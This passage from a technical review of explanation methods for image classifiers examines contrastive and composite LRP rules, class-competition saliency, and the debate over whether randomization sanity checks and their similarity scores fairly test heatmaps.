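Zhang and colleagues tested whether the highest point of the heatmap lay on the right object. On the most informative images, where the object is small and the scene contains at least one other category, the contrastive version raised GoogleNet's accuracy from 60.4% to 72.3% on Pascal VOC and from 37.1% to 48.3% on COCO, a dataset of crowded everyday scenes. The gains on VGG-16 were similar. These heatmaps came from intermediate layers, so the relevance had passed through fewer z-plus matrices than it would on the way to the pixels. At drawing a box around the dominant object in an ImageNet photograph, the contrastive version did much worse than the non-contrastive one,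 with an error of 57.0% against 38.7%, because it usually marked only the most distinctive part of the object.

Gu and colleagues took the idea over into LRP and carried the heatmaps down to the pixels:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}}=\max(0,\;R-R_{\text{dual}}).$$

One of the two versions of contrastive LRP negates the class's weights, as in Excitation Backprop. The other spreads the class's logit evenly over all the other classes and uses their combined heatmap as $R_{\text{dual}}$. On photographs of zebras and elephants, plain LRP gave the same heatmap for both animals, while both contrastive versions marked only the animal whose class was being explained.

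Their numerical evidence is weaker. They masked a 9 by 9 patch around the most relevant pixel and measured how far the output for the true class fell:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP (z-plus) | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, even spread | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, negated weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

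On VGG-16 the improvement over plain LRP is small, and the best method is Guided Backpropagation, whose heatmaps hardly depend on the upper layers. The test uses only heatmaps for the true class, so a method can do well just by highlighting the most conspicuous object.

The ring network shows what the subtraction does. With the input (1, 1, 1), the heatmaps for class 1, before negative values become zero, are:

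| Method | Two layers | Ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 (the logit's actual coefficients) | (0.50, 1.25, −0.75) | (7.52, 3.88, −10.41) |
| Z-plus | (0.44, 0.44, 0.11) | (0.335, 0.331, 0.335) |
| Contrastive, even spread | (0.17, 0.17, −0.33) | (0.002, −0.004, 0.002) |
| Contrastive, negated weights | (0.11, 0.44, −0.56) | (0.005, −0.007, 0.001) |

With two layers, both contrastive versions correctly show that the third input counts against class 1. With ten layers, they give the second and third inputs the wrong sign, but the heatmaps still differ between classes. After clipping and rescaling, the even-spread version marks inputs 1 and 3 for class 1, and inputs 1 and 2 for class 2. Someone who checked only whether the heatmap changes with the class would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

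$R$ and $R_{\text{dual}}$ pass through the same matrices below the top layer. If $v$ and $v_{\text{dual}}$ are the relevances that enter this chain $C$, the difference at the pixels is $C(v-v_{\text{dual}})$. Both vectors have the same total, so a z-plus chain of exactly rank one would give zero. In practice a small difference remains. Subtraction makes it visible by removing what the two heatmaps share, but doesn't increase the upper layers' influence.

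Sixt and colleagues make the same objection. They report that contrastive LRP produces much the same picture as their cat-minus-dog difference, and conclude that the convergence problem remains. They acknowledge that contrastive Excitation Backprop is more sensitive to the class, because the subtraction puts negative entries into the top matrix, but they expect it to lose this sensitivity in a network with additional dense layers.

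Whether the remainder is useful depends on how much of it is signal. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) assumes that the pixels left after removing the "dominant common parts" are the most relevant. That assumption is too strong, as the ten-layer ring shows, but Gu and colleagues have some evidence that the remainder in VGG-16 isn't just noise. They explained eight individual units in the first dense layer for a photograph of a toyshop. Plain LRP gave almost identical heatmaps, while the contrastive heatmaps highlighted a toy lion for one unit, a gorilla for another and a panda for a third. When they masked the patch marked for one unit, that unit's activation often fell the most. They admit that the heatmaps for similar classes remain similar.

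### Subtracting in proportion to probability

The even-spread version of contrastive LRP penalises every other class equally. With 1,000 classes, "elephant" accounts for only 0.1% of what the method subtracts from the heatmap for "zebra", even if an elephant fills half the photograph. Iwana and colleagues therefore start the backward pass from the gradient of the softmax output. For target class $t$ and predicted probabilities $\hat y$, the relevance of output unit $k$ is

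$$R_k=\begin{cases}\hat y_t(1-\hat y_t)&\text{if }k=t\\-\hat y_t\,\hat y_k&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the input (3, 2, 0), the two-layer ring network produces logits of 4, −1.25 and 2.25, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 84.8%, 0.4% and 14.7%. In an explanation of class 1, the softmax gradient places 97% of the subtracted weight on class 3, the only other class with a substantial probability. Contrastive LRP would split that weight equally between classes 2 and 3.

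Iwana and colleagues compared the methods on VGG-16 with 50,000 ImageNet images, masking patches 1 to 9 pixels wide. Their softmax-gradient method lowered the true class's probability more than plain or contrastive LRP at every patch size, although Guided GradCAM did slightly better from 5 pixels upwards. For the second most probable class, the softmax-gradient method was the best at every size. The second result is more convincing, because a heatmap that marks the main object fails this test. The method did poorly when the target filled the whole image or was so minor that the subtraction overwhelmed it, as with "chocolate sauce" in one example.

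Sixt and colleagues don't discuss this variant, but their argument applies to it. The backward pass uses z-plus in every layer except the first, which has its own rule for pixel values. Only the starting vector is new, and its entries sum to zero, so the pattern that all classes share cancels as in contrastive LRP. A better choice of what to subtract can make the remainder more specific to the target, but it can't recover differences that the lower layers have already averaged out.

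### Competition between classes for pixels

Gupta and Arora, in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, compare the heatmaps of all classes instead of subtracting one from another. Let $R_i^{(k)}$ be the score of pixel $i$ in the heatmap for class $k$. The final heatmap for class $y$ is

$$H_i=\begin{cases}R_i^{(y)}&\text{if }R_i^{(y)}>0\text{ and no class scores higher}\\R_i^{(y)}&\text{if }R_i^{(y)}<0\text{ and no class scores lower}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

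The method compares each pixel's scores across classes. If a pixel supports "7" more strongly than "3", it counts as poor evidence for "3", even if its score for "3" is positive. The comparison makes sense only if the scores in each heatmap add up to that class's logit, at least approximately. For gradient times input on VGG-19, the reported relation between the summed scores and the logit is roughly linear. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it needs the heatmaps of all 1,000 ImageNet classes to explain one of them.

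With competition, the gradient times input heatmap on VGG-19 became almost blank after any layer was randomized, whereas the ordinary heatmap kept showing the bird. The outline of a handwritten 3 likewise disappeared for a network trained on scrambled labels. In a similar cascade on VGG-16 with an unspecified LRP rule, competition also removed much of the bird's outline.

The heatmaps are blank because of the number of classes. With random weights, each of $k$ classes is equally likely to have the highest score for a pixel, so Gupta and Arora expect a pixel in the chosen class's heatmap to become zero with probability $1-1/k$. If pixels where the class has the lowest negative score are also kept, about $2/k$ of the pixels remain, or roughly 100 of the 50,176 in an ImageNet image. A nearly blank heatmap differs from almost any original, so the method is almost guaranteed to pass the randomization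 test. Gupta and Arora argue that this does not happen in a trained network because the chosen class's logit is often two to four times as large as the others, so more of its pixels are kept.

Competition is a reasonable repair for gradient times input. The signed scores already depend on the upper layers, and the heatmaps for different classes mostly have the image itself in common, which competition filters out.

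Under z-plus, if the chain has converged to rank one, every class's heatmap is its logit times the same pattern. The class with the highest logit then has the highest relevance at every pixel and keeps its heatmap unchanged, while every other class with a positive logit gets a blank one. Randomizing the top layer almost never leaves the original class with the highest or lowest logit, so its heatmap goes blank and the method passes the test, even though the upper layers affect only whether the pattern appears.

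Before convergence is complete, tiny differences determine which scores survive competition. In the ten-layer ring network, competition turns the z-plus heatmap for class 1 into (0.335, 0, 0.335). The second input's score drops to zero because it is 0.004 below the winning scores, while the third input keeps its score even though it is the strongest evidence against class 1.

### Composite rules

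Composite rules change the backward pass itself. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested the usual combination, which applies a signed rule in the dense layers and alpha-beta in the convolutional layers. LRP users had adopted it without anyone measuring its benefit. An optional "flat" rule for the layers nearest the input divides each unit's relevance equally among all its inputs, regardless of their activations and weights.

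They illustrate it on VGG-16 with a photograph that contains a "Tiger Cat" and a "Bernese Mountain Dog". With z-plus throughout, the heatmaps for the two classes mark the same areas. With LRP-0 throughout, the heatmaps are so noisy that they are hardly more useful to a viewer. The composite heatmaps separate the two animals, with positive relevance on one and negative relevance on the other. The flat rule affects the scale of the detail. The cat's fur stands out without the rule, but only a coarse region remains when the rule is used in every convolutional layer. The result then resembles a class activation map, which weights the last feature maps by their importance for the class.

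Their localisation scores $\mu_w$ support the practice:

| Rule | Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, $\alpha=2$, flat first layer | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| Composite, $\alpha=1$ | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.94 | 1.64 |
| Z-plus throughout | 1.49 | 1.61 |

Replacing z-plus with LRP-0 in the dense layers raises the score by 79% on Pascal VOC but by 6% on ImageNet. A rule that restores sensitivity to the class should help most where several classes share an image, so this difference is encouraging, though the two networks also differ. The advantage on ImageNet is not entirely consistent. Without the correction for object size, using z-plus in every layer puts 69.9% of the positive relevance inside the box, slightly more than the 69.0% for the composite with $\alpha=1$.

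Of all the repairs, using different rules for dense and convolutional layers does the most to restore the influence of later layers. In VGG-16, the dense layers pass relevance down with its sign, and the convolutional layers use the alpha-beta rule. Sixt and colleagues found no convergence in the dense layers, and the heatmaps changed when they randomized the network. But the changes looked like local scaling of a fixed image structure. Their convergence measurements (CSC) explain this, since relevance vectors begin to align as soon as the pass reaches the convolutional layers.

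VGG-16's last feature map is a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 512 channels at each. The dense layers can send a different amount of relevance to every position, positive or negative. Since convolutions merge channels faster than distant positions, much of the difference between regions survives. If the channels had converged completely, the heatmap would be

$$R^{(1)}=\sum_{p=1}^{49}s_p\,c_p ,$$

where $c_p$ is a fixed pattern of pixels for position $p$ and $s_p$ is the amount of relevance it receives. The dense layers would then control only the 49 numbers $s_p$. They could brighten the region around the cat, darken it or reverse its sign, but they couldn't choose which edges or hairs stand out within it.

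Kohlbrenner and colleagues present the fur in the Tiger Cat heatmap as a feature that activates "Tiger Cat". On the account above, however, the same fur could appear in the heatmap for any class, with a different strength or sign. If so, the heatmap is good evidence that the cat's region supports the class, but poor evidence that the stripes do.

ResNet-50 gains little from a composite rule. It averages each channel over the whole 7 by 7 grid and then has a single dense layer, so the signed rule covers one layer of weights instead of VGG-16's three. Sixt and colleagues point out that the averaging also gives every position the same gradient vector. Positions can still receive different amounts of relevance because their activations differ, but the next layers down are convolutions on that small grid, where alpha-beta soon evens out differences between regions and between channels. Sixt and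 colleagues found that the composite rule did not prevent convergence across the whole image.

The number of signed layers also matters in the ring network, although it has no distant positions to protect. With z-plus in all ten layers, 0.4% of the initial difference between two classes reaches the input. Replacing z-plus with LRP-0 in the top layer raises that share to 0.9%, and replacing it in the top three layers raises it to 5%. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested only VGG-16 and CaffeNet, which both end in several dense layers, so their scores don't show how well composite rules localise objects in a network like ResNet-50.

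## Whether the similarity scores reward noise

The experiments so far treat a heatmap that survives randomization as a fault of the explanation method. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blame the test instead in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, which a computer vision conference published in 2023. Five of the six authors had helped create LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome. Their first objection is that the similarity scores favour noisy heatmaps. (Their second, that random upper layers leave much of the network's behaviour in place, is a separate question.)

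### Two tests, two rankings

Binder and colleagues ran two tests on three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0), using the first 1,000 validation images. They compared the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP rules.

In the randomization test, they reset the dense layer to random weights like those a network has before training, then continued downwards in blocks. They divided each heatmap by the root mean square of its values, then measured the similarity of the heatmaps with SSIM. Adebayo and colleagues had normalised by extreme values, which are unstable because a single pixel can determine them and because the largest value in a random sample tends to grow with the size of the sample.

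The occlusion test removes evidence from the image and leaves the network unchanged. Binder and colleagues found the 30 patches of each image with the highest average relevance, replaced them one after another with the same patches from a blurred copy, and recorded how far the softmax score fell. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so the altered image looks less artificial than one with random patches. The patches were 8 or 15 pixels wide, so 30 of them cover at most 4% or 13% of a standard ImageNet input, respectively.

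The randomization and occlusion tests ranked the methods in nearly opposite order. Under randomization, the heatmaps from the gradient methods changed most, while those from Guided Backpropagation and the LRP rules stayed much closer to the originals. In the occlusion test, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP rules clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

"LRP" again covers very different rules here. One variant in the occlusion test chooses $\beta$ separately for each unit. If $P$ is the sum of the unit's positive contributions and $N$ is the size of its negative ones, the rule sets

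$$\beta=\min\left(\frac{N}{P-N},\,3\right).$$

For an active unit without a bias, this rule matches LRP-0 until $N$ exceeds three quarters of $P$, when the cap applies. The example unit has $P=1.5$ and $N=0.5$, so $\beta$ is 0.5 and the portions are 1, 0.5 and −0.5, as before. For the nearly cancelling unit, whose LRP-0 portions were 100, 50 and −149, the capped rule gives 2.67, 1.33 and −3. Unlike z-plus, this variant keeps the negative contributions and limits only the amplification.

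### Why unrelated heatmaps score best

Binder and colleagues trace the disagreement to the formula for SSIM. Its first factor compares the mean values of two patches and equals 1 if the means are the same. The second compares their patterns. For the same patch in two heatmaps $A$ and $B$, this second factor is

$$\frac{C_2+2\sigma_{AB}}{C_2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}.$$

The covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ is positive if the two patches tend to have their high and low values at the same pixels. The variances in the denominator measure how much each patch varies on its own.

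The theorem holds the means fixed and assumes that the covariance is not negative. The smallest possible score then occurs at a covariance of zero, where the size of the score is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{C_2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}.$$

With variances of 0.05 and a $C_2$ of 0.0009, a common value for images scaled from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.009. Two patches of independent noise have an expected covariance of zero, so a method that outputs fresh noise each time gets practically the best score available. Allowing negative covariances changes little, because the score for noise remains close to zero.

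Partial noise also helps. Suppose two heatmaps have equal means, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.9. Ignoring the small constants, their SSIM is 0.9. Adding independent noise of variance $v$ to each heatmap leaves the covariance unchanged but raises both variances, so the score becomes

$$\frac{0.9}{1+v}.$$

Noise as strong as the original pattern lowers the similarity score to 0.45, and noise with three times the pattern's variance lowers it to 0.23. The noise does not make the method any more sensitive to what the network learned.

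Rank correlation has the same property, because it is the covariance of the ranks divided by the product of their standard deviations. If negative covariances are excluded, its lowest possible value is zero, which is also the score for unrelated heatmaps. Binder and colleagues add that the covariance of the ranks is non-negative exactly when the covariance of the values is, but this isn't true in general. For example, the heatmaps (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 100) and (5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 100) have a large positive covariance but a rank correlation of −0.14. The theorem about rank correlation still holds, because it only makes an assumption about the ranks.

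They also considered the mean squared error, for which a high value means a large change. After division by the root mean square, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{MSE}=2-2\cos(A,B),$$

where $\cos(A,B)$ is the cosine similarity of the two heatmaps. Identical heatmaps score 0, unrelated heatmaps with means near zero score about 2, and a heatmap and its negative score 4. In the experiments, the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2. Binder and colleagues call this conspicuous and suggest that it may come from noise in the gradients.

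A value of 2 doesn't show that noise is the cause, though, because a noise-free method that explained two unrelated functions with two unrelated patterns would also score about 2. Comparing an unchanged network's heatmaps on slightly altered images gives better evidence of noise. In later measurements of this kind on ResNet-50, gradient times input was about five times less stable than z-plus.

The mean squared error is also biased against heatmaps without negative values, whether or not they contain noise. Two unrelated heatmaps of this kind score only 1 if each has a mean equal to its standard deviation. A z-plus heatmap could therefore change completely and still appear less sensitive than a gradient heatmap.

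The same image and network always give the same gradient, so the "noise" in it is not random. The gradient changes with the weights because the network's linear regions change. A defender of the gradient could therefore say that the test has detected real dependence on the model. Binder and colleagues would reply that the gradient's rapid variation in deep networks has little to do with the prediction. Both can be right, since the test was meant only to detect dependence, but then a lower similarity score doesn't mean that one explanation is better than another.

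### Ranking methods and failing them

The theorem is a good reason not to rank methods by their similarity scores, but a heatmap that stays the same is still a problem. Noise can lower the score below the similarity of the underlying patterns, but removing noise can't raise it above that similarity. In the example with a covariance of 0.9, the noise-free score is 0.9 because the two patterns are that similar. A noise-free heatmap that depended strongly on the upper layers would still change when those layers did.

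SplitLRP, for instance, kept a rank correlation of at least 0.999 after VGG-16's last three layers were reset. Rank-one convergence explains this high similarity, while a lack of noise only makes it possible to measure. The nearly identical z-plus heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" are further evidence for this explanation, because that comparison involves no random weights.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanation, and they allow the similarity score as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization has any effect. But they object to using it to choose between two methods that both pass. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise describes passing the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should meet.

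Using the test this way requires deciding how much change is enough. If any change counts, almost no method fails, since even the z-plus heatmaps for the cat and the dog differ slightly. One sensible threshold would be the change that a little noise in the image causes while the network stays the same. If randomizing the upper layers changes the heatmap no more than that, a user can't see their influence. This comparison would also expose a program that draws fresh noise each time, because its output would change just as much with the network unchanged.

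Researchers still use the criticised scores. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tests the heatmaps of a new image transformer called HiT using absolute rank correlation and absolute Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves. Randomizing the final linear layer reduced the rank correlation more steeply than the Pearson correlation. The size of the change therefore depends on the score, which is harmless when checking one method but not when comparing several.

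### Occlusion as the arbiter

The gap between the two rankings counts against the randomization test only if the occlusion test is the better test. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is imperfect, because replacing patches produces partly implausible images and the scores depend on how the patches are replaced. They still prefer it because it is run on the network people will use, whereas randomization creates a network nobody would deploy.

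Guided Backpropagation beats the gradient on the occlusion test, even though its heatmaps stay the same when only the last layer of VGG-16 is random. These results are compatible because blurring the most conspicuous parts of an object usually lowers the score of the object's class, even if the heatmap would have marked the same parts for any class. The occlusion test can therefore confirm that a heatmap marks important regions without showing that the heatmap depends on the later layers.

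Noise seems to account for much of the gradient's weakness at occlusion. *Playing the Network Backward* includes a related test, pixel flipping, on the image transformer ViT-B/16 and 565 ImageNet images. The test removes pixels in order of relevance and measures the area under the curve of the network's output over the first 20% of removals. The table also gives the largest change in the heatmap after small changes to the image, for 200 of the images. Lower is better in both columns.

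| Method | Pixel flipping | Largest change under small input changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Gamma, $\gamma=2$ | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 6.43 | 0.456 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, 50 in this case. This averaging alone brings the gradient's pixel-flipping score almost level with alpha-beta's, although gamma and AttnLRP still score better. AttnLRP has the best pixel-flipping score but is not the most stable rule, since it changes nearly three times as much as alpha-beta.

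### Smoothing the heatmaps

If noise distorts the randomization scores, removing it before the comparison should correct them. Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed this and a second correction in the workshop paper *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), then developed both in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Two of them, Weber and Lapuschkin, had also worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues.

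The smoothed test makes $N$ noisy copies of the image, averages their heatmaps for the original network, does the same for the randomized network, and compares the two averages:

$$q=\rho\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e_i,\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \hat e_i\right).$$

Here $e_i$ is the original network's heatmap for copy $i$, $\hat e_i$ is the randomized network's heatmap for the same copy, and $\rho$ is a similarity score such as SSIM. Hedström and colleagues recommend 50 copies because using more changed the results little.

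They tested seven methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Smoothing strongly raised the SSIM of gradient-based heatmaps, so part of their apparent sensitivity had come from noise. It barely changed the SSIM of z-plus and Guided Backpropagation heatmaps. This pattern matches what Binder and colleagues' argument implies.

The size of the effect supports their argument less well. The widest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Averaging 50 copies divides the variance of independent noise by 50, so if such noise had caused most of the gap, averaging should have removed most of it, but it removed only about a tenth. This estimate is rough, because noise in neighbouring heatmaps may not be independent and the widest gap may not be between the gradient and z-plus. Still, noise alone probably doesn't explain why the methods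 differ so much.

Smoothing also multiplies the computation and makes the plain gradient hard to distinguish from SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues point out that noisiness is a real property of a method. A user who looks at a single unsmoothed heatmap sees the noise that the test has removed.

### Measuring entropy instead of similarity

Their efficient test avoids similarity scores altogether. It randomizes the whole network and asks whether the heatmap has become more complex. The measure of complexity is the entropy of a histogram. A program sorts the pixels into bins by relevance, finds the fraction $p_i$ in each bin, and calculates

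$$\xi(e)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)} .$$

If 90% of the pixels fall into one bin and 10% into another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomization makes the split even, the entropy rises to 0.69 and the test score is 1.13. The test treats a positive score as favourable to the method, reasoning that there is less to explain in a random network, so its heatmap should look more random. The test needs only two heatmaps per image.

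This stops noisy methods from gaining an advantage, because a heatmap that already looks random can't become much more random. Random heatmaps scored consistently lower under the efficient test than under the original one, though in some settings the epsilon rule, GradCAM or SmoothGrad ranked below them by small margins. Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad, and no method was best on every network.

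The drawback is that a histogram doesn't record positions. If the relevance moved from the cat to the dog without changing its distribution of values, the efficient test would give a score of zero, as it would for an unchanged heatmap.

To compare the tests themselves, Hedström and colleagues made small and large changes to the inputs or weights. A reliable test should give stable results after small changes and different results after large ones. The reliability score runs from 0 to 1. The table shows the published scores averaged over four combinations of network and dataset.

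| Methods under test | Original | Smoothed | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Absolute gradient, z-plus, gradient times input | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Gradient, GradCAM, epsilon rule, Guided Backpropagation | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Guided Backpropagation, GradientSHAP, GradCAM, epsilon rule, absolute gradient | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The improvements are small, and many of the individual differences are no larger than the variation between repetitions. Smoothing made the test slightly less reliable for the group that contains z-plus, the main rule in dispute.

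Hedström and colleagues report that every method they tested changed to some degree and therefore passes the yes-or-no version. This is consistent with the finding that z-plus loses the influence of later layers. Their smoothed test starts at the bottom of the network and their efficient test randomizes everything, so both randomize the lower layers, which determine the heatmap's pattern in a rank-one chain. A method completely unaffected by the upper layers could therefore pass both tests.

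### Measuring paths instead of pixels

The path comparison in *Playing the Network Backward* keeps the top-down order. If $\Pi_A(\zeta)$ and $\Pi_B(\zeta)$ are the probabilities of path $\zeta$ in two networks, the Hellinger distance between them is

$$H=\sqrt{1-\sum_\zeta\sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}} .$$

The measure is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no path in common. The paper uses it instead of the better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence because it stays finite when randomization opens or closes a path. A single backward pass computes it exactly, without listing the paths.

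The distance rose as soon as the first layer was randomized and levelled off near its value for a fully random network. That value is below 1 because some short paths end early in both networks. Without those paths, it is about 1. For individual images, the distance was almost unrelated to heatmap similarity, with absolute rank correlations of at most 0.19.

Changing the measure in this way doesn't answer the objection about noise. Two unrelated distributions of paths are also far apart, so a method that chose its paths at random would get an excellent score. Adding Gaussian noise to the image also steadily increases the distance.

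The paper also reports pixel-level scores, using rank correlation and histogram-of-gradients similarity. On ViT-B/16, the alpha-beta heatmap with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ still had an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 with the original after full randomization, the highest of all the methods, and a histogram-of-gradients similarity of 0.469. For the epsilon rule on VGG-16, the two scores were 0.341 and 0.457. The paper concludes that the failure still holds at the heatmap level.

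On the transformer, alpha-beta kept the most structure under randomization and, in the earlier table, changed the least when the image changed slightly. Both results would follow from Binder and colleagues' argument, because a heatmap with little noise has little to lower its similarity score. They would also follow if the rule averaged away differences as it propagated relevance back to the input.

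## How much a heatmap should change when upper layers are randomized

Binder and colleagues' second objection to the randomization test is that even a noise-free heatmap shouldn't change completely when a network's upper layers are randomized. The randomized network keeps part of its old behaviour, so a faithful explanation should keep part of the old heatmap. They give three reasons: the intact lower layers don't respond to some parts of the image, skip connections carry signals past the random weights, and strongly active units tend to dominate the output whatever the weights are. If they are right, the ideal similarity score is above zero, and a method that scores close to zero may be adding noise or leaving out something real.

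### Features that the lower layers ignore

Binder and colleagues split the network into an intact lower part $\phi$ and a randomized upper part $g$:

$$f(x)=g(\phi(x)).$$

If $\phi$ doesn't depend on a pixel, neither does the output, whatever function replaces $g$. A faithful method should therefore give that pixel little or no relevance, both before and after randomization. Integrated Gradients does so because the gradient with respect to that pixel is zero. Shapley values assign zero to a pixel that never changes the output, and LRP passes relevance mostly along connections with non-zero weights.

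One illustrative experiment kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12 and randomized everything above it, using five random seeds. The LRP heatmaps for the true class still marked faces and hats, the outline of a fish, the contours of fingers, and a ball, a flagstick and a hole. Skin, grass and the surface of a lake stayed largely blank. Explaining the sum of the activations at layer 12, which doesn't depend on any upper layer, again gave low relevance for the lake and the grass.

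The argument holds for a pixel that $\phi$ ignores entirely, but few pixels in a photograph are like that. If the lake changes $\phi$ only slightly, a $g$ with large weights on the activations that change could still make the lake affect the output. The check at layer 12 isn't independent evidence either, because it also uses LRP. If the backward pass from layer 12 to the pixels had nearly converged to rank one, the heatmap for the summed activations would resemble the heatmap for any logit, and the lake would look blank even if the upper layers used it. A better check would be to alter the lake in the image and measure how much the activations at layer 12 change.

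The argument also applies only to the blank areas. Shared blank areas can raise the rank correlation substantially, as the black pixels of MNIST did, but they would have to cover about 95% of the image to produce SplitLRP's 0.999 on VGG-16.

Binder and colleagues suggest comparing heatmaps only on pixels to which the lower layers respond. This would remove the effect of pixels that are blank in both heatmaps, but they propose finding the responsive pixels with an attribution method, which brings back the circularity.

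### Skip connections

If the experimenter randomizes a layer that a skip connection bypasses, the original signal still reaches the layers above through the connection. Binder and colleagues approximate the layers above as linear, which splits the logit into two parts:

$$\hat f(x;\theta)=A(x;\theta)+B(x).$$

Only $A$ depends on the random weights $\theta$. If a method explains a sum by adding the explanations of its terms, its heatmap is the sum of a part for $A$ and a part for $B$, and the part for $B$ stays the same when $\theta$ changes.

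They tested this on ResNet-34 with three ImageNet photographs, comparing all 1,000 logits before and after randomizing a single layer. The two sets of logits remained clearly correlated. For one convolution in the last residual group, they also separated the relevance passing through the skip connection from the relevance passing through the random weights. The skip connection's relevance was practically unchanged. The relevance through the random weights changed strongly but was weaker, so the total heatmap barely changed.

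A small addition to the two-layer ring network has the same effect. Suppose the class 1 logit also receives twice the value of hidden unit 1 through a connection the experimenter leaves unchanged. With the input (1, 1, 1), the LRP-0 heatmap is (2.5, 2.25, −1.75). Replacing the logit's other weights with −1, 0.5 and 0.5, as before, changes it to (1, 0.75, 0.25). The cosine similarity between the two heatmaps is 0.78, compared with −0.70 for the same replacement without the extra connection. LRP-0 is equally sensitive to the weights in both cases, and the heatmap changes less with the extra connection only because the network's function changes less.

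This is a strong argument about randomizing one layer at a time, and Binder and colleagues state its consequence for that version of the test. It doesn't apply to a cascade, which first randomizes the layer that turns features into logits. The skip connections still pass on the old features, but a random classifier now combines them, so $B$ changes too. In the ring example, a cascade would also replace the weight of 2 on the extra connection. BERT has skip connections in every layer, yet Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that after they randomized only the classifier on top, its Integrated Gradients scores no longer resembled the originals.

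Skip connections also can't explain the results on VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have none.

For residual networks, Binder and colleagues suggest removing the skip part from the explanation and testing only the rest. They admit that such refinements depend on the architecture and that the test would no longer be universal.

### Strongly active units

Their remaining argument applies to any ReLU network. Take $n_L$ units with large activations and $n_S$ units with small ones, where each large activation is at least $K$ times each small one. Let $L$ and $S$ be the total contributions of the large and small sets to an upper unit with new random weights.

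If the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, $L$ and $S$ are normally distributed too. Their ratio $S/L$ then follows a Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has heavy tails. Its width is the ratio of the two standard deviations, which is at most $\sqrt{n_S/n_L}/K$. In the *Supplement* by Binder, Weber and colleagues, this gives the bound

$$P\!\left(\frac SL\ge 1\right)\le \frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{n_S/n_L}}\right).$$

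For two sets of equal size and $K=5$, the arctangent is 1.373 and the bound is 6.3%. The supplement also gives a version for average contributions per unit, which better matches how bright two regions of a heatmap look. The next table shows the bound for several cases.

| Ratio of activations, $K$ | Equal sets | Small set four times as large, sums | Small set four times as large, averages |
|---|---|---|---|
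| 2 | 14.8% | 25.0% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 12.1% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 6.3% | 1.6% |

These figures are upper bounds on the probability that the small set's sum $S$ exceeds the large set's sum $L$, given that $L$ is positive. Without that condition, the probability is one half, because both sums are symmetric around zero.

The theorem's wording doesn't quite match its proof. For equal sets and $K=5$, the theorem states that the probability of $0<L\le S$ equals 6.3%. The proof instead assumes $L>0$ and shows that, under this assumption, the probability of $L\le S$ is at most 6.3%. Without that assumption, the probability of $0<L\le S$ is at most 3.1%. Neither slip weakens the argument. But a heatmap's brightness depends on absolute size, and the probability that $|S|\ge|L|$ can be as high as 12.6%.

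To see whether activations in trained networks differ enough, Binder and colleagues measured them on 1,000 ImageNet images in ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. They compared the top 5%, 10% or 15% of activations in each layer with the lowest 10% to 50%, and the resulting probabilities were fairly low. One reason is that ReLU layers contain many zeros, which made up at least 30% of the activations in most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Without so many zeros, the bound can require large differences between activations. When the top 5% are compared with the bottom 50%, there are ten times as many low activations as high ones, and the two groups must differ by a factor of about 16 to keep the probability at 6.3%.

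The last step goes from activations to relevance. If two inputs feed only one unit and both contributions are positive, the input with the larger contribution receives at least as much relevance, in absolute value, as the other. Binder and colleagues prove this for gradient times input, Shapley values and the alpha-beta rule. In a real network, each unit feeds many others and several layers may be randomized. They acknowledge that the theorem covers only a single unit, and they rely on the VGG-16 heatmaps for real networks.

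They also conclude that the absolute relevances of the small set will rarely add up to as much as those of the large set. This doesn't follow if the weak units are numerous. Five times as many units, each with a fifth of the activation, have the same expected total absolute contribution, although the bound for that case is only 13%. The version for averages avoids this problem.

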